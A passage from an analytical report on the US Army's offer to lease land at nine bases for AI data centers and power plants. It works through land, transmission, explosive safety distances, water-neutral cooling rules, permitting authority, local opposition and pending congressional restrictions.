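| Lewis-McChord | 90,000 acres | Not reported | Base and nearby towns rely on groundwater | Solvent in groundwater; protected prairie animals |
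| Pine Bluff | 13,500 acres | Not reported | Beside the Arkansas River | Munitions; old chemical weapons burial sites |
| Sierra | 36,000 acres | Not reported | High desert | Old munitions; solvent in groundwater |
| Fort Rucker | 63,000 acres | Not reported | Humid climate; small towns nearby | Helicopter flight paths; gopher tortoises |
| Fort McCoy | 60,000 acres | Not reported | Cool climate; small towns nearby | Protected butterfly; firing ranges |

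ServerNews adds that most of the sites have grid connections and major gas pipelines nearby. A new plant could still need several miles of connecting pipe, and a pipeline that is already full in winter can't supply it.

The solvent at Tooele is trichloroethylene (TCE), a cancer-causing degreaser that military workshops used for decades. A new well could draw the polluted water toward it and spread the TCE, which is why ServerNews says drilling is ruled out on that parcel. TCE vapor can also rise through the soil into buildings, but a barrier and vents under the floor can block it. A developer at any of the older depots will want a survey of the soil and groundwater before it signs a lease, so that nobody can later blame it for the Army's pollution.

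The protected woodpecker at Fort Bragg nests in old living pines, which take decades to replace. ServerNews describes the parcels there as mixed forest, so they may not be the bird's best habitat, but a developer would have to check before clearing them.

Some of the land may also be close to homes. The contracting documents for the January round included an area at Fort Hood within half a mile of homes and businesses, and several at Fort Bragg within half a mile of civilian housing (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). The November parcels may be different, but if they aren't, noise from turbines and cooling fans will be a bigger problem at these two bases than at Dugway, which Defense One describes as an hour's drive from the nearest community.

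### How much land and power line a campus needs

Bisnow's figure of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts for Fort Bliss works out to about 500 acres per gigawatt. The campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, is less dense, with about 1.2 gigawatts on roughly 1,000 acres. A gigawatt campus with its own plant therefore needs about 500 to 850 acres, preferably in one piece.

Tooele has enough land in total, but its three parcels average only 211 acres. If the parcels are miles apart, each would need its own fence, substation and access road. Fort Bragg's parcels average 128 acres, enough for perhaps 150 to 250 megawatts each.

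A gas plant needs much less land. A 500-megawatt plant fits on 30 to 50 acres, so any of the reported sites could probably hold one. Solar needs far more land per megawatt. At five acres per megawatt, panels covering all 358 acres at Blue Grass would produce about 70 megawatts at noon and perhaps 14 on average.

The power line limits how much electricity a plant can sell. Utilities send power over three-phase lines, for which the formula is:

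power = 1.73 × voltage × current

If the wires at Blue Grass can carry 800 amps, a typical figure for a line of that size, the 69-kilovolt line could move about this much:

1.73 × 69,000 volts × 800 amps ≈ 95 megawatts

Existing customers already use some of that. By contrast, when the U.S. Air Force offered land at Edwards in 2025, it listed 220- and 500-kilovolt connections at the edge of the base. A single 500-kilovolt line can carry well over 1,000 megawatts.

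The weak line at Blue Grass would hurt a power-only project most, because the developer could sell less than 95 megawatts without paying for a new line. A developer with a data center could use most of its electricity on the site. But if the plant broke down, the data center could draw only a little backup power from the grid, so it would need spare generators.

### Safety distances around ammunition

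Ammunition depots have far less usable land than their size suggests, because the Defense Department keeps people and buildings away from stored explosives. For large quantities, its basic formula for the distance to an occupied building is:

distance in feet = K × cube root of the explosive weight in pounds

K is 40 for stores of up to 100,000 pounds and rises to 50 for the largest. Buildings have to be at least this far from a store of 100,000 pounds:

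40 × 46.4 ≈ 1,860 feet

A circle with that radius covers about 250 acres. For 500,000 pounds, the distance is about 3,970 feet and the circle covers more than 1,100 acres, which is more than the Army is offering at any of the three bases with reported parcels. The circles around neighboring stores overlap, so a depot loses less land than their combined area. But much of the land that looks idle at Blue Grass or Tooele is probably there to keep people away from the ammunition.

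The Army has presumably chosen parcels outside the existing circles. Even there, an explosion could break windows and cause minor damage. A data center has few windows, but its transformers and cooling equipment stand outdoors, and an operator would want to know how well they would withstand a blast.

A lease also restricts the depot, because once a company has put up an occupied building, the Army can't store more explosives close to it. This could become a problem, since the Army also wants investors to expand and modernize its ammunition plants and depots. At Pine Bluff, the Hanwha subsidiary's plant for explosives and propellants will need its own safety distances, which could reduce the land available for a data center.

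The Army finished destroying the chemical weapons at Blue Grass in 2023, which removed the most dangerous hazard there, according to Focal News' *Army Seeks Developer for Hyperscale Data Center and Power Plant* (2026). Sierra no longer destroys old ammunition, but a developer there may have to clear unexploded shells before digging.

### The water rules

WHMI, a Michigan radio station, published the most detailed account of the water terms. The notice requires the developer to get all industrial process water, at its own expense, from non-potable sources such as brackish (slightly salty) groundwater, treated city wastewater, or treated runoff from industry or farms. The Army must approve the source, and the project's overall water use must be "net-neutral or better", meaning it takes no more from the area's supply than it returns or offsets.

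WHMI reports that companies can't draw on local aquifers, the underground layers that hold water, while Cook says they should avoid doing so. WHMI is probably right about cooling water, because the wording it quotes is mandatory.

The rule is still confusing, since brackish groundwater comes from aquifers too. The Army most likely means to protect aquifers that supply drinking water. El Paso already desalinates brackish groundwater at a plant on Fort Bliss land, so the method works. But fresh and salty layers often connect, and pumping from one can lower the water level in the other. Bidders who plan to use brackish water should ask about the rule before January 6.

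The notice also doesn't list untreated river water among its examples of undrinkable water, although the Arkansas River runs past Pine Bluff. Downstream towns may also rely on the river.

The Army has become more specific about water since January. That month it asked bidders for plans to use water efficiently, according to Strategic Partnerships. Col. John Oliver later told Defense One that those proposals had to include "net-zero water usage". In November the Army also told companies which kinds of water to use.

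"Industrial process water" presumably doesn't include water for sinks, toilets and fire hydrants. A center with 200 workers might use 3,000 gallons a day for drinking and washing, which is very little compared with what it needs for cooling. At Blue Grass, the developer would have to lay a pipe even for this drinking and washing water.

### How cooling uses up water

In a modern AI data center, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to a heat exchanger. There the heat passes to a second loop, which takes it outdoors.

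The water losses usually happen outdoors. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through moving air and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. The vapor blows away and is lost to the local supply. Salts build up in the remaining water, so operators have to drain some of it and add new water. The saltier the source, the more often they do this, which is a drawback of using brackish water.

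Developers often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, which circulates the same liquid past the chips for years and needs very little water after the first fill. But a center with a closed loop indoors can still evaporate large amounts of water from a cooling tower outside, so its water use depends on how the heat leaves the site.

With dry cooling, fans blow air over sealed pipes, much as in a car radiator. Almost no water evaporates, but the fans use more electricity and make more noise. On hot days, the air may be too warm to provide enough cooling, and the operator has to run chillers, which work like large air conditioners and use much more power. Some newer AI systems reduce the need for chillers because they can use cooling water as warm as 113 degrees Fahrenheit, and outdoor air can usually cool water to that temperature even in a Texas summer. Storage drives and network equipment still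 need cooler air.

### A worked example

Cook cites an estimate that US data centers use 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year, which could rise to as much as 110 billion by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023. Taking the middle of Cook's range gives an average rate:

18 billion gallons ÷ 176 billion kilowatt-hours ≈ 0.1 gallon per kilowatt-hour

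A center with 100 megawatts of computing that meets the Army's efficiency target draws 115 megawatts in total. At the average rate, it would use this much a year:

115,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.1 gallon ≈ 100 million gallons

That is about 275,000 gallons a day, as much as 900 homes use at 300 gallons each. But the average includes many centers that evaporate little or no water. A center that relied entirely on evaporation would use much more. Each gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing the heat from the computers alone would take:

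100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours ÷ 2.5 kilowatt-hours per gallon = 960,000 gallons a day

The operator might also drain 240,000 gallons of salty water a day, so it would need a supply of about 1.2 million gallons a day. At 70 gallons of wastewater per person a day, that is all the wastewater from a town of 17,000 people. A gigawatt of computing would need the wastewater from 170,000 people.

The power plant can use nearly as much water as the data center. An efficient gas plant that uses its exhaust heat to make steam, and cools the steam with a tower, evaporates around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. Supplying the 115 megawatts would take another 550,000 gallons a day. For an ordinary data center, the power company handles this water use. On an Army base, the developer owns both the data center and the plant, so the net-neutral rule should cover both. Small gas turbines without a steam system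 need hardly any cooling water, and steam plants can use dry cooling, though it reduces their output on hot days.

Dry cooling would save nearly all of this water. Suppose that for the data center it takes an extra 8 megawatts on average, at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour:

8,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.06 ≈ $4.2 million a year

That saves about 350 million gallons, at a cost of about $12 per thousand gallons. City water is often cheaper, but developers can't use it for cooling here. The realistic alternative is a pipeline from a wastewater plant. Paying off ten miles of pipe at $3 million a mile would cost about $3 million a year for 20 years at 8 percent interest, not including water, treatment or pumping. WHMI also reports a 25-year lease, so the developer wouldn't have much longer than those 20 years to recover the cost.

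The two options cost roughly the same, and dry cooling removes the need to find the water. But its extra 8 megawatts would raise the center's power usage effectiveness from 1.15, the Army's target, to 1.23. The water rule is a requirement rather than a target, so a developer who can't meet both should probably miss the efficiency target. Chips that accept warm cooling water would make it easier to meet both.

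### What an offset has to achieve

If a center evaporates 960,000 gallons a day from the local supply, the developer has to make up the same amount, for example by fixing leaks. A town of 40,000 that uses 4 million gallons a day might lose 15 percent of it, or 600,000 gallons, to leaks. Stopping half of that loss would save 300,000 gallons a day, less than a third of what the developer needs.

Farming offers larger water savings in the West. An acre of irrigated alfalfa uses roughly 2.5 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). The center's 350 million gallons is about 1,070 acre-feet, so the developer could offset it by paying farmers to stop irrigating about 430 acres. Offsetting a one-gigawatt center would take more than 4,000 acres, and the farmers and their suppliers would lose business.

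An offset is only real if it saves water that people would otherwise have used. If a town was about to fix its leaks anyway, a developer who pays for the work saves no extra water. The savings also have to come from the river or aquifer that the project depletes, and at the right time of year. Water saved in winter does little for a stream that runs dry in August unless a reservoir can store it. The savings have to last as long as the lease, and someone other than the developer has to measure them.

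Even a data center that uses treated wastewater isn't necessarily net-neutral on water. If a town now releases that wastewater into a river, people downstream may depend on it, and the river loses whatever the data center evaporates. In the Tooele area, this could reduce the flow into the Great Salt Lake, which is already shrinking.

Returning used cooling water to the sewer doesn't replace the water that evaporates, and a city can refuse to take it. In July, Walton (2026) reported in *Cheyenne Suspends Industrial Wastewater Discharge Amid Bacterium Discovery at Meta Data Facility* that wastewater containing resistant bacteria had entered the sewers of Cheyenne, Wyoming, from a site where Meta is building a data center. During the suspension, a developer that counted on returning its water would have had to stop or find somewhere else to put it.

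### Who else wants the water

Several large projects in Tooele County may soon need water. The Army has two bases there, and *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County* (Banta, 2026) notes that the Dugway project still isn't final. A Goshute tribe opposes that project because it fears the data center would deplete the groundwater, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*.

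Private developers want to build a shipping, manufacturing and data center hub near the Great Salt Lake's southern shore. State water officials held a hearing in July on the hub's wastewater permit, and opponents outnumbered supporters, according to KPCW's *Concern about data center impacts on Great Salt Lake grows* (2026). *Hundreds gather in-person and online in opposition to proposed Tooele data center* (Hassett, 2026) reports that the permit would let a local infrastructure district build a treatment plant near the edge of the lake. The plant might eventually supply reclaimed water to the depot, but the developers would probably want that water for the hub.

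Thurgood (2026) reported in August, in *Tooele County residents worry proposed changes could bring a data center*, that county officials had considered setting standards for data centers, while some residents wanted a ban and cited the area's limited water. A depot project that used dry cooling would address much of the concern about water.

Kentucky Governor Andy Beshear wants a project at Blue Grass Army Depot to follow the state's order on data centers, according to *Proposed data center at Blue Grass Army Depot should follow state regulations* (Buczek, 2026). The order requires developers to give the state an early plan for their energy supply, which would show how they intend to get around the weak power line.

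Press coverage of the nine bases has so far included no local utility's estimate of how much water or electricity it could spare. Bidders will need those figures, and a letter from the utility would be more useful to them than a politician's general promise of support.

### What each base could support

The table is a best guess from land and water alone. It is much less certain for the six bases without reported parcels.

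| Base | Most plausible project | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood | Gigawatt campus | Very large base; Killeen and nearby cities produce plenty of wastewater |
| Sierra | Gigawatt campus with dry cooling | Ample land and few neighbors, but little water |
| Tooele | Campus of several hundred megawatts with dry cooling | Enough land in total, but split into three parcels |
| Blue Grass | Campus of several hundred megawatts with dry cooling | A fair-sized site with no water and a weak power line |
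| Lewis-McChord | Smaller campus | Wastewater from Tacoma, but protected prairie and groundwater |
| Pine Bluff | Smaller campus | Small base that also needs room for explosives |
| Fort McCoy | Smaller campus with dry cooling | Cool air, but few people and little wastewater |
| Fort Bragg | Power plant, perhaps with a small data center | Small wooded parcels with doubtful water |
| Fort Rucker | Power plant, perhaps with a small data center | Tall stacks and hot exhaust could endanger student pilots |

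A single large parcel or a nearby high-voltage line could move any of the six up the table. Sierra could drop several places because it is remote, and a developer may struggle to find workers, fiber-optic cables or a tenant there, even if the land is ideal.

Fort Bragg ranks low partly because water would have to be piped to its parcels. Neighboring Fayetteville has more than 200,000 people and produces enough wastewater to supply a very large campus. If the city has some to spare and the parcels are close enough to its treatment plants, the water problem could be solved fairly cheaply, though the parcels would still be small.

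Fort Bragg and Fort Rucker may be the hardest bases for the Army to find developers for. Their land seems to suit a power plant better than a large data center, but a plant on its own would have few buyers for its electricity there.

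## Who can approve, delay or block a project

A company that wants to build a data center on private land usually needs a city or county to approve the site, and opponents often win at that stage. On an Army base, the city or county generally has no vote. The Army decides whether to lease the land and writes the study of the project's environmental effects. But state agencies issue many of the permits a developer needs, and most sites need pipes or power lines that cross someone else's land.

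| Decision | Who makes it | Could it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | The Army | Not by itself, though a court can order the Army to redo it |
| Air permit | Usually a state or regional air agency | Yes |
| Permit to fill wetlands | The Army Corps of Engineers, with the state's consent | Yes, if the site has protected wetlands or streams |
| Power plant license and electricity sales | State and federal utility regulators | Yes, in some states |
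| Zoning | City or county | Generally no |
| Water, sewers and roads outside the fence | Cities, counties and utilities | Sometimes |
| New laws and conditions on spending | Congress | Yes |

### The Army's environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires the Army to study a project's effects before it signs a lease. A data center on private land often needs no federal study, because no federal agency has to approve it. A developer who chooses a base avoids a local vote but must go through this federal review.

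The Army decides how thorough the review has to be:

- A categorical exclusion means no study. The Army has long used one for leases that don't change how the land is used, which wouldn't fit a power plant on empty ground.
- An environmental assessment can take up to a year and run to 75 pages. It ends with a finding that the project has no significant effects or a decision to study it further.
- An environmental impact statement is for projects with significant effects. The limits are two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for an unusually complex project.

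A large campus with its own gas plant seems to require a full environmental impact statement. But the Army could do a shorter environmental assessment instead if the developer agrees to measures, such as dry cooling and sound walls, that keep the effects from being "significant". If the Army picks developers by mid-April 2027 and starts its studies then, an assessment could last until spring 2028 and a full statement until spring 2029. A developer who won't order turbines before signing a lease would have to wait until the study is finished to order them.

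President Trump's July 2025 order on data centers shortens the process. He told agencies to look for existing exclusions that could cover large data center projects and to write new ones. He also made it possible for these projects to join a federal program with public timetables for permits. Opponents of projects in that program have two years to sue instead of the usual six. And he told agencies to settle endangered species questions once for common kinds of construction, rather than project by project.

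Trump's order also tells agencies to presume that they can skip the review if federal money covers less than half of a project's cost. That suits a private project with a federal loan, but it probably won't help one on a base, because the Army's decision to lease the land triggers the review even if the Army spends nothing.

Two other changes in 2025 may matter more. The Pentagon replaced the services' separate review rules with a single set, which leaves officials largely free to decide whether the public sees a draft. The Army attached its review procedures to the June solicitation. The Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on these reviews and let agencies leave out the effects of separate projects. The Army might use that ruling to leave out the effects of a gas field that supplies the plant, but it would have a harder time leaving out those of a pipeline built only for the campus.

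Even a study that finds serious harm wouldn't force the Army to drop a project, because the law requires it only to examine harm, not to avoid it. Opponents can sue over a poor study, and if they win, a judge usually orders the Army to redo it. The delay could still end the project if its lenders or tenant won't wait.

A federal agency may try to approve a data center with little review, as the Interior Department has already done. Its Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data center on public land in June 2026 by amending a right-of-way it had granted earlier, according to Groetzinger (2026), in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* The bureau held no public comment period and prepared no new review. Groetzinger, who writes for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, thinks the shortcut could hurt the AI industry. The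 Army has no earlier approval to amend on unused land, though it could draw on old studies of the same base.

If a project may harm a protected species, the Army has to consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which normally has up to 135 days for a formal consultation. The woodpecker at Fort Bragg and the songbird at Fort Hood could require this. The gopher tortoises at Fort Rucker probably wouldn't, because the species is federally protected only farther west. The Army must also consult tribes about historic and sacred places, but they can't veto a project through that process.

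### Air and water permits

The air permit is probably the most powerful tool a state has over a gas plant. The developer can't start building without one, and the agency has up to a year to decide after it receives a complete application. The public can comment on the draft permit.

A 500-megawatt plant running all year produces about 4.4 million megawatt-hours. A very clean one emits about 0.05 pounds of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, for each megawatt-hour:

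4.4 million megawatt-hours × 0.05 pounds = 220,000 pounds, or 110 tons

The strictest federal permit rules apply to plants of this kind, with a steam turbine, if they emit 100 tons or more of pollution a year. Simple turbines without catalytic controls would emit around six times that amount. A developer can't avoid the rules by splitting the plant into smaller units, because regulators add up the emissions from everything on one site under one owner.

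Air pollution rules are stricter where the air already violates federal limits. Federal regulators have listed part of Tooele County, Utah, as violating the ozone limit. If the depot's parcels fall inside that area, a large gas plant would need tighter emission controls, and the developer would have to pay other polluters to cut their emissions by more than the plant adds.

Onsite generators "carry with them local pollutants", Johnson, a researcher at North Carolina State University, told Salon (2026) in an article about a private data center in Utah. Generators on a base would too, and the nearest neighbors may be soldiers' families. But a state agency can't refuse a permit because a project is unpopular. If the plant meets the standards, the developer can challenge a refusal and will often win.

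Washington and California also charge large polluters for carbon dioxide. At $50 a ton, a 500-megawatt plant emitting 1.6 million tons a year would owe $80 million a year. A developer at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington or Sierra Army Depot in California would need a legal opinion on whether the charge applies on the base before setting a price for its electricity.

A project may need one permit to discharge wastewater and another to fill wetlands or streams. The Corps of Engineers issues the wetland permits and would also negotiate the lease, although different offices do the work. Trump's order told the Corps to consider a streamlined permit for data centers. In 2026 the Corps listed data centers among the projects that can use an existing streamlined permit if they destroy no more than half an acre of wetlands or streams.

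A state can block a project that needs a federal permit to discharge into protected waters. If the state refuses to certify that the discharge meets its water standards, the federal agency can't issue the permit. This power could matter at Pine Bluff, beside the Arkansas River. It's less likely to matter at the desert depots, where there may be no protected wetlands and a developer can use dry cooling to avoid discharging anything.

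At Lewis-McChord, it is unclear which agency would issue a discharge permit. Washington State issues most discharge permits within its borders, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept authority over permits for federal facilities. A private data center on federal land may or may not count as a federal facility, so a bidder should ask both the state and the EPA early.

### Licensing the plant and selling the power

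Several states require a license for a large private power plant, apart from the air permit:

| State | Base | Who licenses a private gas plant | From what size |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sierra | Energy Commission | 50 megawatts |
| Kentucky | Blue Grass | Electric generation siting board | 10 megawatts, if it sells to the wholesale market |
| North Carolina | Fort Bragg | Utilities Commission | Any size, unless it is for the owner's use |
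| Texas | Fort Hood | No state license needed | |
| Washington | Lewis-McChord | The governor, advised by a state council | 350 megawatts |
| Wisconsin | Fort McCoy | Public Service Commission | 100 megawatts |

Once a plant is running, who regulates its electricity sales depends on the buyer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees most wholesale sales, meaning sales to utilities and other resellers, while states oversee sales to final customers. Texas regulates both kinds of sale on its own grid, which covers most of the state. The plants in the June round would sell to the public grid, so they would mostly be wholesalers. If a plant sold electricity directly to a nearby data center, the state would oversee the sale because the data center is a final customer.

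In some states, a developer can't sell power directly to a data center company without a utility's license. North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a nonprofit became a public utility when it sold solar power to a single church. A developer at Fort Bragg that sold power to a separate data center company could have the same problem. The simplest solution is for one company to own both the power plant and the data center and charge its tenant for space, but the utility might argue that the rent is really a payment for electricity.

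The Army must also follow state rules on utility service in most cases when it buys electricity. The local utility could object if the base started buying its everyday power from the developer. It would have little reason to object to the developer supplying power during a blackout, because the utility would have none to sell.

Any plant that connects to the public grid also needs a study by the utility or the regional grid operator. The study determines which lines the developer has to pay for, and in crowded areas it can take years. Texas also lets the grid operator cut off new customers of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. A campus with its own plant could handle a cutoff more easily than most of these customers.

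### Zoning, and whose law applies

Cities and counties generally can't use zoning to keep a project off federal land. How far state law applies depends on how the federal government acquired each piece of the base.

On some base land, the state long ago gave the federal government all its authority, making the land a federal enclave. State laws passed after the transfer usually don't apply there unless Congress allows them. On other land, the two governments share authority, or the federal government is only the owner and private companies follow most state laws. Since 1940, the federal government has had to formally accept authority over land it acquires, and in many cases it never did. The Army assembled many bases piece by piece, so the rules can change from one parcel to the next.

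Congress lets states enforce their air and water pollution laws on bases of every kind, so the kind of base matters most for power plant licenses, noise limits and laws about who can sell electricity. In 1990 a federal appeals court let Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota choose its own utility because the base was an enclave, even though state law assigned part of the area to a different one. A developer at Fort Bragg might be able to use that reasoning, but only if its parcel is also an enclave, which depends on the parcel's history. The Army's real estate office can look up that history, and bidders have until January 6 to ask.

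A 1987 Supreme Court ruling roughly defines how far states can regulate private companies on federal land. The Court let California require a permit limiting environmental damage from a mine in a national forest, but assumed that the state couldn't decide how the land was used. By that logic, Kentucky can limit air pollution from a developer's project at Blue Grass Army Depot but can't block a data center there because it objects to the location.

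A statewide pause on data centers could delay or block projects on Army bases. Texas Governor Greg Abbott announced a moratorium until state regulators could audit all projects, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a temporary stop to new construction. Neither governor can forbid the Army to sign a lease. But if Abbott's moratorium also stops state agencies from issuing permits to data centers, a developer at Fort Hood could sign a lease and still be unable to build.

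Local governments in North Carolina have limited power to block data centers on private land and almost none to block them at Fort Bragg. Axios (2026) reported in February that Chatham County, Gates County and the town of Canton had each passed a 12-month moratorium on data centers. Many local governments there say that a state law prevents them from rezoning land to exclude data centers permanently.

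Utah has an unusual state body, the Military Installation Development Authority, that could further weaken a county's position. The state created it to develop land on and around bases, beginning with Hill Air Force Base, and it can take over planning from local governments in its project areas. It is already under scrutiny for its role in the private data center that Salon covered. Nobody has announced a role for it at Tooele Army Depot, but a developer who wanted to avoid the county would have a reason to seek its involvement.

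### Pipes and roads outside the fence

A local government that can't zone the campus may still be able to bargain with the developer. Its best tool is probably the treated wastewater that the Army suggests for cooling, to protect local drinking water. The city owns that wastewater, and its council or utility board can refuse to sell it, set a high price or attach conditions.

Dry cooling removes most of a water utility's leverage, because the staff need little drinking water and it is easy to truck in if the utility refuses to supply it.

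Local governments have less say over gas pipelines. An interstate pipeline company that gets approval for a new branch from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can take the land it needs, with payment, even if the county objects. State law governs pipelines that stay within one state, and many states give their operators similar powers.

Moving heavy equipment by road is more likely to delay a project than block it. A large gas turbine can weigh more than 300 tons, and the trucks that carry it need permits for each state and county road and may need stronger bridges. A county can reasonably ask the developer to pay for road repairs, but it would have trouble defending an outright permit refusal in court if it lets other heavy loads through. Unlike the campus itself, a temporary camp for construction workers on private land would need ordinary local approval.

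Local leaders may not want to use any of these tools against the Army, whose base may be the area's biggest employer. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (September 2026), a public radio investigation, describes leaders trying to balance their neighbors' concerns against their community's traditional support for the military. Its headline says they "may be powerless to stop" the projects, which is broadly right about the decision to lease but too strong for a campus that needs the city's wastewater.

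### Fairbanks tries to stop one

The best example of how this works in practice is in Alaska, where the Air Force offered 12 parcels on three bases in April 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* reports that developers would handle their own permits, as they would under the Army's terms. One possible site, near Eielson Air Force Base outside Fairbanks, includes part of a military recreation area.

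On August 27, the Fairbanks North Star Borough Assembly adopted its 2027 lists of requests to state and federal lawmakers. Both lists include a data center moratorium, according to *In legislative priorities, Fairbanks North Star Borough Assembly doubles up* (Gilchrist, 2026). Although the assembly has power over local land, it could only ask those lawmakers for help with the base.

The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *Data center accountability is common ground for Alaskans* describes the request as a temporary pause on new commercial data centers. The center also lists what residents want to know, including how many permanent jobs a project would bring, how it would affect electricity rates, and whether local and tribal governments would see the plans before anyone makes major commitments. The Air Force or a developer could answer most of these questions without giving up the project.

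By the fall, some of the complaints were about the process. Residents and veterans met in Fairbanks on October 29 at a town hall called "Nobody Asked Us", according to the press release *Alaskans Sound Alarm Over Massive AI Data Center Proposals* (Families Over Billionaires, 2026). The organizers oppose the projects, so the event is weak evidence of how many Alaskans agree with them.

The Army's notice is still new, and the strongest local reactions have come from places that were already arguing about data centers. Kentucky's governor wants state rules to apply at Blue Grass, and Tooele County residents were debating a ban months before the Army offered the depot. Communities near the other seven bases may react more strongly once they know which company would build there and what it plans.

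### What the polls and ballots measured

Most Americans don't want a data center nearby, though surveys disagree about how large the majority is.

| Survey | Date | What it asked about, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2026 | A data center being built in their area | 71 percent opposed |
| Fox News | July 2026 | Whether construction should slow down or speed up | Nearly 8 in 10 voters for slowing down |
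| Annenberg Public Policy Center | August 2026 | New data centers in their area | About 3 in 5 adults opposed |

The Gallup and Fox News figures come from Center for Western Priorities' *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), and Cook reports the Annenberg result. Opposition to local projects is probably rising, even though Gallup found 71 percent opposed and Annenberg, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, later found about 60 percent. Annenberg also found that opposition had risen by "12 percent" in about four months. Its spring figure was therefore about 48 percent if that means percentage points, or about 54 percent if it means a relative increase. Both are far below Gallup's figure from nearly the same time, so the two organizations must have asked or sampled differently. For example, offering people a neutral answer usually lowers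 both support and opposition. Because of this difference, only the change within Annenberg's own survey is much help in judging the trend.

Opposition was strongest among people under 30 in the Annenberg survey. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) found that the issue cuts across party lines and has produced unexpected alliances. The Army is therefore less able to count on support in the conservative areas around many of its bases.

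As reported, none of these questions mentioned a military base, a project that makes its own power or a limit on water use. Those features might win some people over, but they might also raise new worries, such as living near a possible military target. A survey of people around the nine bases would be much more useful than another national one.

Voters also opposed data centers on November 3, 2026, rejecting them in nearly all of 41 local measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count relayed by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) gives a slightly lower number in its headline and names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. The counts may differ because one town can vote on several measures. These measures can't bind the Army,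 and they are a poor guide to national opinion because they reach the ballot mostly where people are already angry.

### The veterans' call for a pause

On November 11, Veterans Day, a group called Veterans for Public Lands asked the Interior Department to pause new data centers on federal land, according to EconoTimes' *Veterans Group Urges Interior to Pause Data Center Projects on Federal Land* (2026). The group also wants the next Congress to advance a moratorium bill within its first 100 days. It argues that stronger protections for the public and natural resources should come before more development. The article also reports worries about communities, water quality and energy supplies.

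*Veterans call for protecting public lands amid data center push* (Kime, 2026) describes an appeal to the Interior Department from a nonpartisan group that former service members founded to protect places like national parks. The appeal doesn't clearly cover the nine bases, because Interior runs most public land but doesn't decide what the Army leases. An idle field inside an ammunition depot is also public property, but people can't hike or hunt there without the Army's permission. A few western bases include public land that Interior has set aside for the military, and the department might have a say over those parcels.

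A moratorium passed by Congress could apply to the bases if it defined federal land broadly. The new Congress starts on January 3, 2027, so its first 100 days end in mid-April, about when the Army may be choosing developers.

A week after the veterans, 115 groups asked for an immediate moratorium on data centers on public lands, citing unresolved legal, environmental and tribal concerns, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Proposals for public land go beyond the Army's plans and include 17 data center campuses, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*. Most of this campaign is about land the Army doesn't control, but veterans are unusually awkward opponents for the Pentagon, and they could easily start opposing projects on bases next.

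### What Congress has tried

Congress could end the program by changing the leasing law. So far, its members have mostly tried to attach conditions through the annual defense bills:

- Representative John Garamendi's proposed certification for data center leases would have to reach Congress 90 days before the Army signed one. The text, which the House Armed Services Committee published, also asks for a detailed description of the center's military use. That would be hard to write for a purely commercial center.
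- The committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centers on June 4 and approved the bill by 44 to 12, according to E&E News' *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*. Garamendi's was probably one of them.
- House appropriators added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases to a separate spending bill, Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reported on June 26.
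- The Senate's defense bill has a section titled "Mandatory grid impact and infrastructure power requirements for enhanced use leases", in the contents published by Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation.
- Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, got a limit on foreign-made electronics into the House defense bill, which the House passed in July.

The Mills provision worries the Army most. It would stop companies on leased military land from using certain chips, circuit boards and other parts because of where they were made. The Army warned that this could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion in private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). AI servers contain parts from many countries, and a developer can't easily replace a circuit board that Nvidia or its suppliers chose. The provision could therefore stop a data center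 for reasons unrelated to water, noise or electricity bills, while leaving the power plant beside it unaffected.

Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan wants an outright ban. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June, would have added one to the defense bill. In July she introduced a separate bill, which suggests that the amendment had failed. The bill would permanently ban large AI data centers on federal land, including military bases, and require agencies to remove existing ones (Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib, *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers*, 2026). The *No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) lists five cosponsors, all Democrats. Only one of them, Mark Pocan of Wisconsin, comes from a state with one of the nine bases, and his district doesn't include Fort McCoy. The bill has almost no chance while Trump can veto it.

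Conditions are more likely to pass than a ban because members of both parties can support them. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes growing scrutiny of the leases in Congress, and Representative Veronica Escobar has raised El Paso's concerns about Fort Bliss in a letter. The provisions take effect only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Bidders still have reason to plan for them, since a law could pass in 2027, before the Army signs its first lease from this round.

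### The Army's answer to its neighbors

The Army expected opposition from the start. In the January notice, it asked bidders for a plan to talk to local people and "assess local sentiment and any risks or opposition", Nieberg reported. That wording presents neighbors mainly as a risk to the project, and the Army leaves much of the work of consulting them to a company that wants the lease.

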